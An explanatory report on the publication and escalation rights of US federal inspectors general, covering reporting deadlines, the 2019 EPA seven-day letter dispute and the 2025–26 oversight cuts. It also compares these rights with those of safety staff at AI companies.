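# Publication and escalation rights of inspectors general and AI safety teams

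## What inspectors general are and who receives their reports

An inspector general heads an independent audit and investigation office inside a US federal agency. The office looks for fraud, waste and mismanagement in the agency's programs and recommends fixes, but it cannot order them. Its power comes from reporting to the secretary, director or administrator who runs the agency (the agency head), to Congress and, for much of its work, to the public. The companies that build the most capable AI models also employ safety staff to look for problems, and these staff mostly advise too. Whether they may take a bad finding past their own managers, and to whom, is a newer question, though inspectors general have dealt with a version of it for nearly fifty years.

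### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Federal agencies had internal auditors long before they had inspectors general. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with weak audit and investigative units that had failed to deal with it. A House committee proposed putting those units under one official who would report directly to the secretary and run no programs. Congress created that office in 1976, added another in the new Department of Energy in 1977, and then passed the Inspector General Act of 1978, which set up 12 more on a common plan. The Senate committee behind the 1978 bill wanted to remove the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programs they audit. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a regularly updated primer from the Congressional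 Research Service, recounts this history.

Congress has substantially amended the Act four times. In 1988 it extended the Act to many smaller agencies. In 2008 it set up a council of inspectors general and required their offices to put their reports online. In 2016 it strengthened inspectors general's access to agency records, and in 2022 it placed new limits on removing them.

As of July 2026 there were 70 statutory offices, meaning offices established by law rather than only by an agency's own directive. The Act governs 63 of them: 33 at Cabinet departments and other large agencies, and 30 at smaller bodies such as the National Science Foundation, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Amtrak. Separate statutes govern the other seven, which cover the Central Intelligence Agency, the intelligence community as a whole and five legislative branch agencies.

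The president nominates and the Senate confirms the inspectors general for 35 posts, which cover the 33 large agencies and the two intelligence offices. The head of the agency or entity fills the other 35, so the leaders of those organizations choose who examines them. These figures include vacant posts, of which there were many in 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service quotes a general counsel of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, who argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointing authority and the organization under audit. Others reply that presidential nomination and Senate confirmation can politicize the job. The law requires both kinds of appointing authority to ignore party and choose on integrity and professional ability. Nearly all inspectors general serve without a fixed term, and the president or the entity head can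 remove them, though the duty to explain a removal to Congress varies.

### Audits, inspections and investigations

The offices mainly conduct audits, inspections and investigations. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the inspector general's staff used all three to review how long veterans waited for medical care. They audited wait times at multiple facilities across a regional network, inspected a single facility for access and quality of care, and investigated employees at one facility who had allegedly manipulated the wait-time figures to meet scheduling goals.

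An audit usually covers a whole program and must meet the Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, which require more evidence and documentation than the standards for inspections do. An inspection, which some offices call an evaluation, tends to be narrower, covering one site or one aspect of a program. Both normally end in recommendations to the agency. An investigation examines what particular people did, whether they are employees, contractors or grant recipients, and can lead to prosecution, dismissal or a ban on further government contracts.

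Johnson and Newcomer (2019), in *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*, the opening chapter of their book on inspectors general, put the offices' combined workforce at over 13,000 and their combined budget at $2.7 billion in 2016. In fiscal year 2017, the offices issued 3,828 audit and evaluation reports and counted $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries. Johnson and Newcomer caution that such measures can overstate the difference the offices make and, in other respects, fail to capture it.

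### Strong powers to look, none to command

An inspector general has considerable power to find things out. The office can go directly to agency records, subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and hire its own staff. Under the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, an inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency head or the head's immediate deputy, and no other official in the agency may supervise the office at all. Even those two may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. (Some agency heads have a national security exception.)

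Inspectors general have no power to fix the problems they find. Agencies have no legal obligation to accept a recommendation, as Johnson and Newcomer note, although they must respond to it and account for its status. An inspector general also cannot do the agency's job. A Justice Department legal opinion, *Inspector General Authority to Conduct Regulatory Investigations*, applied this limit to the Department of Labor, which enforces a number of regulatory statutes. The inspector general there may investigate how well the department conducts its regulatory investigations, but generally may not conduct them in the department's place.

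An inspector general who ran programs, or could dictate how others ran them, would soon be auditing the results of his or her own decisions. The restriction prevents that conflict, which the 1978 Act was meant to remove, but it also allows agencies to leave recommendations unimplemented. The Congressional Research Service, in *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026), reported over 12,000 open inspector general recommendations as of October 2026. That figure includes fixes that are under way or slow as well as refusals, but it shows how much inspectors general depend on others to carry out their recommendations.

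That somebody is usually in Congress. The same paper observes that reporting an issue to Congress will often get an agency to act, even though the inspector general cannot compel it to. This is the judgment of people who watch the process closely, not a measured effect, but Congress has clear ways to apply pressure. It controls the agency's budget and legal authority, and can call its head to testify at a public hearing alongside the inspector general. The agency faces none of that pressure over a recommendation that only its head has read.

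### Reporting to two masters

The U.S. Code requires an inspector general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, abuses and deficiencies in the agency's programs. This duty is called dual reporting. The inspector general must also recommend corrective action and report on its progress.

"Fully" leaves inspectors general little room to tell Congress a milder story than the agency head heard, and "currently" means they should not hold news for the next scheduled report. They are to keep both informed through the reports that the Act requires "and otherwise", which covers a good deal of ordinary practice. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General*, a Congressional Research Service review written twenty years after the Act, gives testimony at congressional hearings as one example.

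Reporting to both an agency head and Congress is uncomfortable, and people in the field call it "walking the barbed wire fence." An inspector general needs a working relationship with the agency head, who can adopt the recommendations. Congress wants candor, sometimes about matters the agency head would prefer to handle quietly. An inspector general who leans too far toward either side may be suspected of having been captured by it.

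Johnson and Newcomer describe one case in which the relationship between an inspector general and an agency head broke down. Clark Ervin became acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security after its creation in 2003. He and the secretary, Tom Ridge, disagreed sharply about which policies and risks the office should examine. The disagreement turned personal, the two men met infrequently, and communication between the department's staff and the inspector general suffered. Ervin was also nominated for the permanent post, but the Senate committee did not act on the nomination for nearly two years, and it appears to have died in 2004 by agreement between the committee and the White House. Reporting to Congress as well as to the agency head therefore does not guarantee an inspector general the support of Congress.

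### Escalation, publication and the possible recipients

Two terms help compare inspectors general with others who examine an organization from the inside. An **escalation right** is the right to take a serious finding to someone above or outside the management it concerns. A **publication right** is the right to make a finding public without the organization's consent. A person can hold one without the other. For example, an auditor who may go to the board of directors but must otherwise keep quiet has only an escalation right.

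Inspectors general have both publication and escalation rights, and many of these are also duties. When an inspector general issues a document recommending corrective action, the law requires the office to send it to the agency head and to the congressional committees responsible for the agency. The office may also give it to any member of Congress who asks. It must post the document on its own website within three days of submitting the final version to the agency head. An agency head has much less reason to pressure an official who is required to send a document than one who can choose whether to send it.

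The posting rule does not authorize an inspector general to publish anything that another law keeps confidential, such as classified information. Inspectors general also send some reports to Congress through the agency head, who forwards their twice-yearly summaries and, within seven days, any report of a particularly serious or flagrant problem. The agency head may add comments to these reports but may not alter them.

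What can happen after a finding depends on who receives it. Management runs the program, so it can usually fix a problem fastest, but it may have caused the problem or have reasons to play it down. Some organizations have a board above management. Most large agencies have a single head and no board, but a number of smaller ones answer to a board or commission. In a company, the board of directors is the highest internal authority and can replace the chief executive.

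Outside the organization, a legislature can hold hearings, change the law and, for a public agency, cut the budget. A regulator has narrower powers, but it can demand information or impose penalties where a statute gives it that authority. An inspector general with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must promptly tell the Attorney General, and Justice Department prosecutors then decide whether to bring a case. The public has no formal power, but an agency or a committee will find a report much harder to ignore once it is in the news. Johnson and Newcomer point out that news stories about waste also lead to calls for an inspector general to investigate.

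### The safety staff of AI companies

Safety staff are employees of an AI company whose job is to assess or reduce the risks of its models. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described several such groups. A preparedness team forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, research teams worked on reliability and alignment (keeping models to human intentions), and platform safety teams wrote the rules of use, monitored users and models, and enforced the rules. The company can reorganize these groups whenever it likes. In August 2026, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had folded the preparedness team into other groups. Safety staff are also few. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) guessed very roughly that the people focused on making AI safe might fit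 on one transatlantic flight. Like inspectors general, safety staff generally recommend and do not decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Leadership could evidently still override the group in July 2026, when the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, urged OpenAI to remove that power.

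AI companies differ from public agencies in three ways that matter for disclosure. First, an AI company is private property, and ordinarily so is what its employees write at work, whereas an inspector general's audit is a government document that the law pushes toward publication. Second, much of what safety staff know may be a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The results of a dangerous-capability test, for example, can both warn the public and help competitors. Third, no legislature creates and funds the company and expects regular reports from its safety team, as Congress does with an agency and its inspector general. Lawmakers can impose reporting duties on a company, but its internal reporting chain ends at the board. Reports also go to the board under the White House accord that six AI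 companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all three. The accord is voluntary. The companies have since agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, but according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

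## The semiannual report and the publication of audits

Inspectors general have fixed reporting dates, unlike the auditors in the White House accord. Two of these dates each year are for the semiannual report, a summary that goes to Congress through the agency head. An agency head who dislikes a finding can delay the summary but has no say over when the audit itself appears on the inspector general's website.

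### From the agency head to Congress to the public

Section 405 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets the timetable for the semiannual report. Each report covers the six months that end on March 31 or September 30, and the inspector general must give it to the agency head by April 30 or October 31. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to the congressional committees and a further 60 days to make copies available to the public. (The section still speaks of copies on request "at a reasonable cost", though offices now put the reports online.)

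The agency head sends Congress a companion report at the same time. It contains any comments from the head and tables showing what the agency did about earlier audits, such as how much improperly spent money it recovered and how much it wrote off. It must also explain why the agency has not finished acting on older audits. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, combines the two reports. Its *Semiannual Management Report to Congress* opens with a message from the administrator and includes the inspector general's report as an appendix.

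Section 405 implicitly bars the agency head from altering the inspector general's text, because it requires the head to transmit the report and provides a separate place for the head's comments. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, says agencies "are forbidden to edit" these reports.

The delays add up. Suppose an office discovers a problem on October 1, the first day of a reporting period, mentions it nowhere else, and everyone then takes all the time the law allows:

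| Step | Latest date | Days since October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting period ends | March 31 | 181 |
| Inspector general gives the report to the agency head | April 30 | 211 |
| Agency head sends it to Congress | May 30 | 241 |
| Agency head makes it public | July 29 | 301 |

That is the worst case. A problem discovered on March 31 takes at most 120 days to become public, and agencies usually publish sooner than the deadlines require. From 2020 to 2024, Cabinet departments' reports came out an average of 53 days after the end of the reporting period, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Still, the semiannual report is too slow for urgent news. Particularly serious problems have a seven-day route to Congress, and most other findings reach the public in an audit long before the semiannual report appears. The report is more useful for showing whether the agency later fixed the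 problem and whether it cooperated.

### What the report must contain

The main text of section 405 of Title 5 still shows an old list of 22 items that the semiannual report must contain, and the current list of 16 appears only in the notes underneath. This is because Congress rewrote much of the list on December 23, 2022, then four days later moved the whole Inspector General Act into Title 5 using a text that predated the changes. Inspector general offices use parts of both versions. The Department of Education's inspector general, for example, numbers most items by the old text but cites a transitional clause for one that exists only in the new.

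The list of unfinished recommendations probably matters most in practice. It used to cover only "significant" ones, but according to the U.S. Code notes it must now include every recommendation from earlier periods on which the agency has not completed corrective action, along with the potential savings. A separate 1994 law gives the agency head six months from an audit report to decide what to do about it and 12 months to finish doing it. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the inspector general must name the matter in every semiannual report until the work is done, but the agency faces no fine or court order.

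A "management decision" is the agency's formal answer to an audit's findings and recommendations. Until the 2022 changes, inspectors general had to report any significant management decision they disagreed with. Congress removed that requirement, along with one to summarize every older report on which the agency had made no decision. Inspectors general may still include both kinds of information, because the list of required contents is a minimum. But the removal matters especially when an agency flatly refuses to act, because the Act defines a decision to do nothing as "final action" as soon as the agency makes it.

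Inspectors general must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with their independence, such as budget constraints designed to limit the office, or incidents in which the agency resisted oversight or significantly delayed access to information. They must include the agency's justification. They must also summarize each formal complaint they made to the agency head about refused information or assistance.

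Finally, the report must describe each audit, inspection or evaluation that the office closed without disclosing it to the public, and each closed, undisclosed investigation of a senior government employee. This is a sensible way to handle work that has to stay private, because the inspector general can withhold a review but must still tell Congress that it took place.

The 2022 amendments also require a report when an inspector general is removed, transferred or suspended from duty. Within 15 days, the acting replacement must send Congress an account of the office's current work, including the type of offense and the agency involved in each investigation. A president can still fire an inspector general during an investigation, but Congress should at least learn which investigations were open.

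### Three days to post an audit

The three-day posting rule in section 404(e) is much faster and does not involve the agency head. It covers documents that recommend corrective action, and section 420(b) sets the same deadline for audit, inspection and evaluation reports. An investigation into one person's conduct generally falls outside both provisions unless the resulting document recommends a corrective action to the agency.

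The Education Department's inspector general issued a review of special education in Omaha's public schools on December 19, 2025, and the web copy has December 22 in its file name. The semiannual report that summarizes the review is dated May 2026, about five months later.

Since 2022, an inspector general who names a specific business or nongovernmental organization in an audit or similar report has had to notify it. The organization then has 30 days to submit a written response, which the office attaches to the report online. The 30 days begin on the date of publication, so the organization can't use them to delay the report. An organization that refused to give the inspector general information loses the right to respond.

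There are three main limits on what an inspector general may publish. The reporting sections do not authorize public disclosure of:

- information that another law specifically protects;
- information that an executive order protects for reasons of national defense, national security or foreign affairs;
- details of an ongoing criminal investigation, unless they are already in a public record.

These limits apply to public disclosure. Under section 405, nothing in the Act permits anyone to withhold information from Congress, with a narrow exception for tax records. But the office needs a whistleblower's consent before revealing their identity to Congress or the public.

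Under a rule on government contracts, congressional committees may receive more information than the public. Semiannual reports must include an annex on significant contract audits, such as those that question more than $10 million in costs. The inspector general may black out parts that are exempt from public release, but must note each deletion and send the full annex to the relevant committees within seven days.

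In practice, offices have some discretion over the public version. The Education office's policy is to treat final products as public unless they are sensitive or exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on access to government records. Where practical, it removes the exempt passages and posts the rest.

These rules apply only to offices under the Inspector General Act. The seven with their own statutes follow whatever reporting rules those statutes contain. The CIA's inspector general, for example, writes a classified semiannual report, which the director forwards to the congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service notes that the inspectors general of the Army, Navy and Air Force are another separate category. Some intelligence agencies within the Defense Department have inspectors general under the Act. These inspectors general have no blanket exemption,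 but the limit on classified information will keep much of their work offline.

### What two Education reports disclosed about resistance

The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, No. 91* (2026) covers April through September 2025. It came out in February 2026, after the legal deadline of January 29. Most of it is routine. The office issued 13 reports and questioned about $21 million in spending, all of it in one audit of Wisconsin. The office found that the state had used pandemic aid to serve 184 nonpublic schools that did not qualify. Wisconsin disagreed with the findings.

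The report's unusual material is in the tables near the back, which cover refused information and interference. The inspector general's office had been reviewing how staff cuts affected the Education Department's operations. On May 23, 2025, the acting inspector general told Education Secretary Linda McMahon that the department was unreasonably denying and delaying access to documents, staff and information. The department had replied that the material was deliberative and the subject of litigation. The office answered that neither was a reason to withhold information from an inspector general, whose office is part of the department. The department had also insisted that one of its lawyers attend any interview with its staff, a condition that affected a second review as well. The office warned that this could make the information less complete or reliable.

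The interference item is meant to produce disclosures like this one. The account names the official who received the complaint and gives both the department's argument and the office's answer. It appeared almost nine months after the complaint, with the dispute still unresolved. René Rocque, the acting inspector general who had complained, lost that position shortly after meeting McMahon, according to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

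The next report, the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, No. 92* (2026), is dated May 2026 and covers October through March. Its entries for refused information, interference and unpublished reviews, by contrast, all read "Nothing to Report". Yet the trade publication K-12 Dive reported that in June the office released an 83-page report on the staff cuts, in which it objected that the department had withheld documents and interviews. The office wrote that the department had repeatedly cited the court cases without explaining how they related to the office's access.

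One innocent explanation is that the office lists only new incidents, since the formal complaint dates from the earlier period. The office may also have become more cautious under new leadership, and the two documents don't show which explanation is right. Either way, "Nothing to Report" is weak evidence that an agency is cooperating. Someone who read only the May report would have assumed that the dispute was over, but the audit-style report a month later showed that it was continuing.

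The number of unfinished recommendations fell from 95 to 89 between the two reports, but the potential savings stayed at exactly $36,034,359, so the department had closed some recommendations but none that reduced the potential savings. About 96% of that sum comes from two audits, one of subsidy payments to a student loan company and one of Texas's handling of aid for displaced students.

The May list also leaves out the Wisconsin audit, which accounted for all the questioned spending in the previous half year. The office gives no reason. Perhaps the department had not yet made its management decision, since its six-month deadline was March 29, two days before the reporting period ended. If so, the office would have had to include the audit under the old requirement to summarize every report still awaiting a decision. The current requirement, which covers every earlier recommendation with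 unfinished corrective action, seems to apply to it too.

### Fewer reports in 2025 and 2026

The May report from Education's inspector general listed four audits and inspections, down from ten in the previous report. Other departments' offices slowed down too, though mostly by less. The Partnership for Public Service compared the first half of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 through March 2026) with the average for 2020 to 2024. Inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports on average. Audit output fell at 11 departments and rose at two. The largest drops the analysis mentions were 66% in audits, at Education, and 59% in investigations, at Housing and Urban Development.

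These figures are counts, as the Partnership acknowledges, so a short inspection of one facility weighs as much as a study of a national program. The 43-day government shutdown of October and November 2025 is a more serious complication because it took up almost a quarter of the half year under study. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when it discusses late publication, but doesn't separate its effect on the number of reports. Some of the 15% and 25% probably reflects lost working time that the offices could make up later.

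The staffing figures are harder to put down to a temporary interruption. By May 31, 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The offices with the deepest cuts also had the steepest declines in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in inspector general's staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
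| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership's explanation is that investigations are mostly discretionary, so a shrinking office gives them up first to complete the audits the law requires. That is plausible, but evidence from three offices can't rule out other causes they share, such as a change of leadership. President Trump had fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet department inspectors general since returning to office. *Undoing Accountability*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more removals under Trump than under all other presidents combined. Congress had, on average, declined the administration's requests to reduce the offices' funding, so its budgets had not driven the cuts.

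Semiannual reports for the half year that ended in September 2025 also took longer to reach the public, averaging 106 days instead of the usual 53. The delay is little cause for concern, because the shutdown fell in the weeks when offices prepare and send these reports, and 106 days is still within the roughly 120 that the law allows. The average returned to normal in the following period.

The Department of Homeland Security was an exception. Its report took nine months, about five more than the law allows, and its next one had still not appeared by mid-August 2026. The inspector general's office blamed "unprecedented government shutdowns", and it did go through three funding lapses that year. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a report is late because the inspector general was slow or because the agency head held it back. The law sets deadlines for both but no penalty for missing them.

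### The shutdown of Oversight.gov

Meeting a duty to publish online also depends on funding for the website. The council that coordinates inspectors general runs Oversight.gov, a public library of more than 34,000 reports from most of the offices. It also operates 28 of the offices' own websites, including the hotlines whistleblowers use to report fraud and abuse.

In October 2025 these sites went down after the White House budget office did not release the council's money for the fiscal year that began on October 1. According to an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, some addresses returned error messages, and another showed only hotline information and a notice about a "funding issue". Oversight.gov was back by February 2026, when it carried the Education report on the withheld documents.

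The interruption affected semiannual reports as well as individual audits. Since 2022 an office has been able to fill in parts of its semiannual report with links to information already posted on its own site or Oversight.gov. This avoids much duplication, but the links fail when the sites are down. For the 28 offices whose websites the council runs, both sites went down at once. A House bill with Republican support would abolish the council and move some of its responsibilities to the budget office, NOTUS reported.

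### Changes made before publication

The posting rule applies to final documents, and the inspector general decides what is in them. The most detailed allegations about how inspectors general have used that power since 2025 concern the Department of Veterans Affairs. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins, before Trump fired the sitting inspector general and chose Mason for the job. NOTUS interviewed Mason and staff in the office and obtained draft reports.

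The office used to issue public alerts about especially alarming problems before it had finished the full review, but Mason ended them. Two people familiar with the decision told NOTUS that the secretary's office had complained that the alerts distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed the change and called the alerts burdensome and not impactful. She also delayed reports on the department's new electronic health records and limited discussion of staff shortages in the office's publications. She said this was because the office was waiting for a clearer outline of the department's workforce goals, and because medical staff's concerns about shortages amounted to "hearsay".

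In at least one case Mason removed whole sections from a draft. They described how the loss of primary care doctors had affected the rest of the system. Employees thought they belonged in the report because medical staff had raised the problem during the review, while Mason told them that it was outside the report's scope. (The article's subtitle mentions "deleted pages", and cuts of this kind seem to be what it means. It gives no instance of an office taking a published report off the web.)

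The office used to give Congress's veterans' committees a week's notice of a report and offer a briefing on anything that wasn't routine. Mason now briefs them only as a report comes out, and only if members ask. According to one employee, she also asked whether staff could take concerns to the department's leaders without writing about them publicly.

None of this obviously breaks the three-day rule, because the deadline doesn't apply to an alert that the office never wrote or to a paragraph that the inspector general deleted from a draft. The requirement to describe closed, unpublished reviews would not cover these cases either, because the office did publish the report. An inspector general's publication right protects the office against the agency, but it doesn't allow the auditors who wrote the draft to publish over the objection of their own inspector general.

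Mason told NOTUS that the office remains independent. She said that she passes the secretary's concerns on to her staff but makes the final decisions alone, and that the work is "not about 'gotcha' with the department." A White House spokesperson said that Trump was restoring integrity and transparency to the government and that his nominees were highly qualified. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, said at a staff meeting that Congress wanted inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary" and that their independence should reduce friction with the agency.

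Harrison is right that the Act places inspectors general inside their agencies and expects them to help the agency head. But the Act also requires them to keep Congress fully informed, and ending the alerts and advance briefings does not seem to help with that. Mason disputes the motive for those changes, but not that she made them.

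## The seven-day letter and the EPA case of 2019

The Education inspector general's complaint about withheld documents took almost nine months to appear in a semiannual report. Particularly serious problems can reach Congress much faster, through a report known as the seven-day letter. Inspectors general have rarely sent one, but in 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent one about the conduct of the agency's chief of staff, and both sides published their documents online.

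### What section 405(e) requires

The rule is only two sentences long. Under section 405(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, an inspector general who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programs and operations must report them to the agency head immediately. The head must then send the report to the appropriate congressional committees within seven calendar days, together with any comments he or she wants to make. As with the semiannual report, the text must go to Congress unaltered, according to the Congressional Research Service, although section 405(e) doesn't use that word. (Documents from before the 2022 recodification cite the same rule as section 5(d) of the Inspector General Act.)

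Congress defined seven other terms in section 405, including "questioned cost" and "senior Government employee", but left "particularly serious or flagrant" undefined. In practice the inspector general decides what qualifies. This makes it hard for an agency head to reject a letter by saying the problem is too small. It also lets an inspector general who doesn't want to send a letter decide that the problem isn't serious enough.

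The choice matters most when an agency refuses to hand over information. Under section 406(c)(2), an inspector general must report an unreasonable refusal to the agency head "without delay", but Congress need not hear about that report until the next semiannual summary. If the inspector general considers the refusal particularly serious or flagrant, Congress should hear about it within a week.

The obvious weakness is that the letter goes through the agency head, who may be the person at fault or may be protecting that person. Section 405(e) makes no exception for this and sets no penalty for a head who misses the deadline. Congress doesn't seem to regard the arrangement as a mistake, because it used a similar one in 2022 for serious problems inside inspectors general's own offices. The chair of the Integrity Committee, a panel that handles allegations against inspectors general, reports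 the problem to the inspector general who runs the office. That inspector general then has seven days to send the report, with comments, to the president, Congress and the agency head. (Complaints from intelligence employees follow a related timetable under a 1998 law.)

An agency head who delayed sending a letter to Congress would be taking a risk, because the inspector general has a copy and a separate duty to keep Congress informed. The committees would probably find out about both the problem and the delay.

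### Two refusals by the chief of staff

The EPA Office of Inspector General sent its *Seven Day Letter* (2019) to the EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, on October 29, 2019. Charles Sheehan, the acting inspector general, reported that Wheeler's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, had refused to cooperate fully with an audit and a separate investigation.

The audit concerned congressional testimony by Deborah Swackhamer, a member of a federal advisory committee. Jackson had obtained a draft before she testified, and the auditors wanted to know who had given it to him. They asked him in an interview on October 3, and he declined to say. When the lead auditor followed up by email, Jackson replied on October 21 that he was "not going to involve others or point fingers" and added, "Welcome to Washington."

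Sheehan's letter does not give the subject of the investigation. Investigators interviewed Jackson on July 24, but he ended the interview before they had finished. They contacted his scheduler repeatedly from late September to arrange another. On October 8 Jackson wrote that he would not meet them until they told him what the interview was about. An official in Sheehan's office answered the next afternoon that Jackson was not entitled to advance notice, but could reasonably expect topics the same as or similar to those in July. Seventeen minutes later Jackson wrote that he was not participating and that the official should stop contacting him unless he had more substantive information.

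On October 15 Sheehan's office asked Wheeler to direct Jackson to sit for the interview, and a day later it asked the associate deputy administrator, Doug Benevento, to make him answer the auditors. On October 18 Sheehan met Benevento and the EPA's general counsel, Matthew Leopold, and offered some minor accommodations. On October 21 Jackson offered to answer the investigators' questions in writing. The office declined because its protocols do not let employees set the conditions of an interview.

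On October 24 Sheehan emailed Wheeler and Benevento a full draft of the seven-day letter and gave them until the close of business on October 28 to secure Jackson's cooperation. Neither replied, and Sheehan sent the final version on October 29. In it he quoted a message that Wheeler had sent to all EPA employees in August 2018, telling them that it was "imperative and expected" that they give the inspector general access to personnel and information. He also listed five congressional committees that should receive the letter and asked Wheeler to notify him at the same time as the committees, so that he would know at once if the letter had not gone out.

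### The seventh day

On November 5, the day of the deadline, Wheeler called Sheehan and offered a second interview with Jackson. Benevento and Leopold then called to arrange the interview and to ask Sheehan to withdraw the letter as moot or "toll" it, meaning stop the seven-day clock. Sheehan said he welcomed the interview but would not withdraw the letter.

Wheeler used his right to comment and wrote to the committees the same day. He told them that Sheehan's refusal to withdraw the letter was "troubling" and undermined the cooperative relationship between the agency and its inspector general. The Washington Examiner's *EPA fights agency watchdog accusations chief of staff stonewalled investigations* quoted these remarks and gave Jackson's account, taken from emails the agency had released. Jackson said that the inspector general's staff had harassed his assistant while demanding a meeting,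 and had then used a "bait and switch" to try to draw incorrect or inconsistent answers from him. The EPA also published a letter from Jackson to Wheeler, labeled "Full Story", with twelve attachments.

The EPA Office of Inspector General published the seven-day letter on November 6, one day after the deadline. Section 405(e) doesn't mention publication, so an agency head's duty under it ends once the committees have the letter. In this case, the public could read the accusation and the agency's defense within days of each other.

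### The legal dispute

Wheeler had asked his general counsel whether the agency was complying with the Inspector General Act. Leopold answered on November 5 that it was, and the EPA (2019) later released a revised version of his opinion, dated November 8. He argued mainly that an inspector general may ask for an interview but cannot compel one. He relied on a 1999 Supreme Court case about NASA's inspector general. The majority in that case observed that the Act allows inspectors general to subpoena documents but not witnesses, and that they cannot by themselves punish an employee who refuses to be interviewed. An agency head must provide the help an inspector general asks for, but only "insofar as is practicable", and Leopold concluded that the head decides what is practicable.

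Leopold also made a constitutional argument about the audit. He wrote that how a witness's testimony reached the EPA was a matter between the agency and Congress, and that it was up to the agency to decide how to accommodate requests from Congress. This is an odd use of the separation of powers, because a House committee had requested the audit.

Sheehan responded in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reply of Acting EPA Inspector General to General Counsel Memorandum* (2019), dated November 7. He accused Leopold of giving agency staff free rein to refuse requests for information. He also pointed out that Leopold's first opinion had wrongly said the subsection on unreasonable refusals did not exist, apparently because Leopold had consulted a version of the Act from before Congress amended it in 2016. The revised opinion dropped that claim and discussed the subsection at some length.

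Leopold seems to have been right that Sheehan lacked the power to compel testimony. Inspectors general have generally accepted that they lack this power. In a 1998 survey reported in *Inspectors General* (1999), by the Government Accountability Office, 58% of presidentially appointed inspectors general and 60% of those appointed by agency heads said that they should have authority to subpoena testimony. But Wheeler was Jackson's boss and could have ordered him to attend without a subpoena, so Sheehan's lack of power was not much of a reason for Wheeler not to do so.

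Sheehan had the better argument about the deadline. Section 405(e) has no provision for pausing it. If an offer of cooperation on the last day were enough to cancel a letter, any agency head could keep Congress from seeing one by making an offer and then letting it lapse.

Leopold and Sheehan agreed that an inspector general who finds the agency's help inadequate can report to Congress. Leopold, the agency's own lawyer, wrote that this was the inspector general's recourse, while the agency was asking Sheehan to withdraw such a report.

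### What happened next

Two days after Wheeler's offer, Jackson had still not contacted the investigators, according to Sheehan's reply. In December Sheehan's office issued a report on the matter, and Roll Call (2019) noted that the agency had not forced Jackson to cooperate after the seven-day letter. The chairs of several House committees then wrote to Wheeler, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats announced. They called the agency's conduct an effort to obstruct the inspector general, rejected Leopold's legal claims and told Wheeler to instruct all staff to cooperate.

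The legal question was still open in May 2020, when PEER (2020), an advocacy group for public employees in environmental work, and other signers wrote to Wheeler. They complained that the agency's position created a double standard that shielded political appointees from review. Jackson was no longer chief of staff by then, but his departure is weak evidence that the seven-day letter worked, since political appointees leave for many reasons.

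The letter therefore produced an offer of an interview, a written defense from the agency and pressure from the House, but it did not get the auditors the name they had asked for. Sheehan's draft of October 24 had even less effect. Wheeler knew exactly what Congress would read and let Sheehan's deadline pass without a reply. Perhaps he expected House committees under the other party to criticize him whatever he did, in which case one more letter would have done him little harm.

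### How often inspectors general send one

GAO has counted seven-day letters twice. For its 1999 report, 56 of the 57 statutory inspectors general answered a questionnaire, and none reported a letter between January 1990 and April 1998. GAO did not verify the answers. Most of the presidential appointees had held their posts for only three to five years, so they presumably relied on office records or colleagues' memories for the early 1990s. The inspectors general's council had found ten letters from seven inspectors general in an earlier survey, which it updated in 1989.

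Only one of the 62 inspectors general GAO surveyed for *Inspectors General* (2011) had used a seven-day letter in fiscal years 2008 through 2010. In a letter dated May 6, 2009, that inspector general objected to the terms of the agency's settlement of a dispute with a grant recipient. The agency's acting head sent the letter to the chairs of numerous congressional committees six days later. GAO reported that members of Congress took an interest and that the president resolved the issues, but did not name the agency or explain how the president resolved them.

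Together these two surveys cover a little over eleven years and found one letter. They leave a gap from May 1998 to September 2007 and stop nine years before the EPA case, so they are a poor guide to how often inspectors general use the procedure now. Keeping a running count is harder than it should be because semiannual reports are not required to list seven-day letters, so someone has to ask each office.

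### Leverage, or a Congress left in the dark

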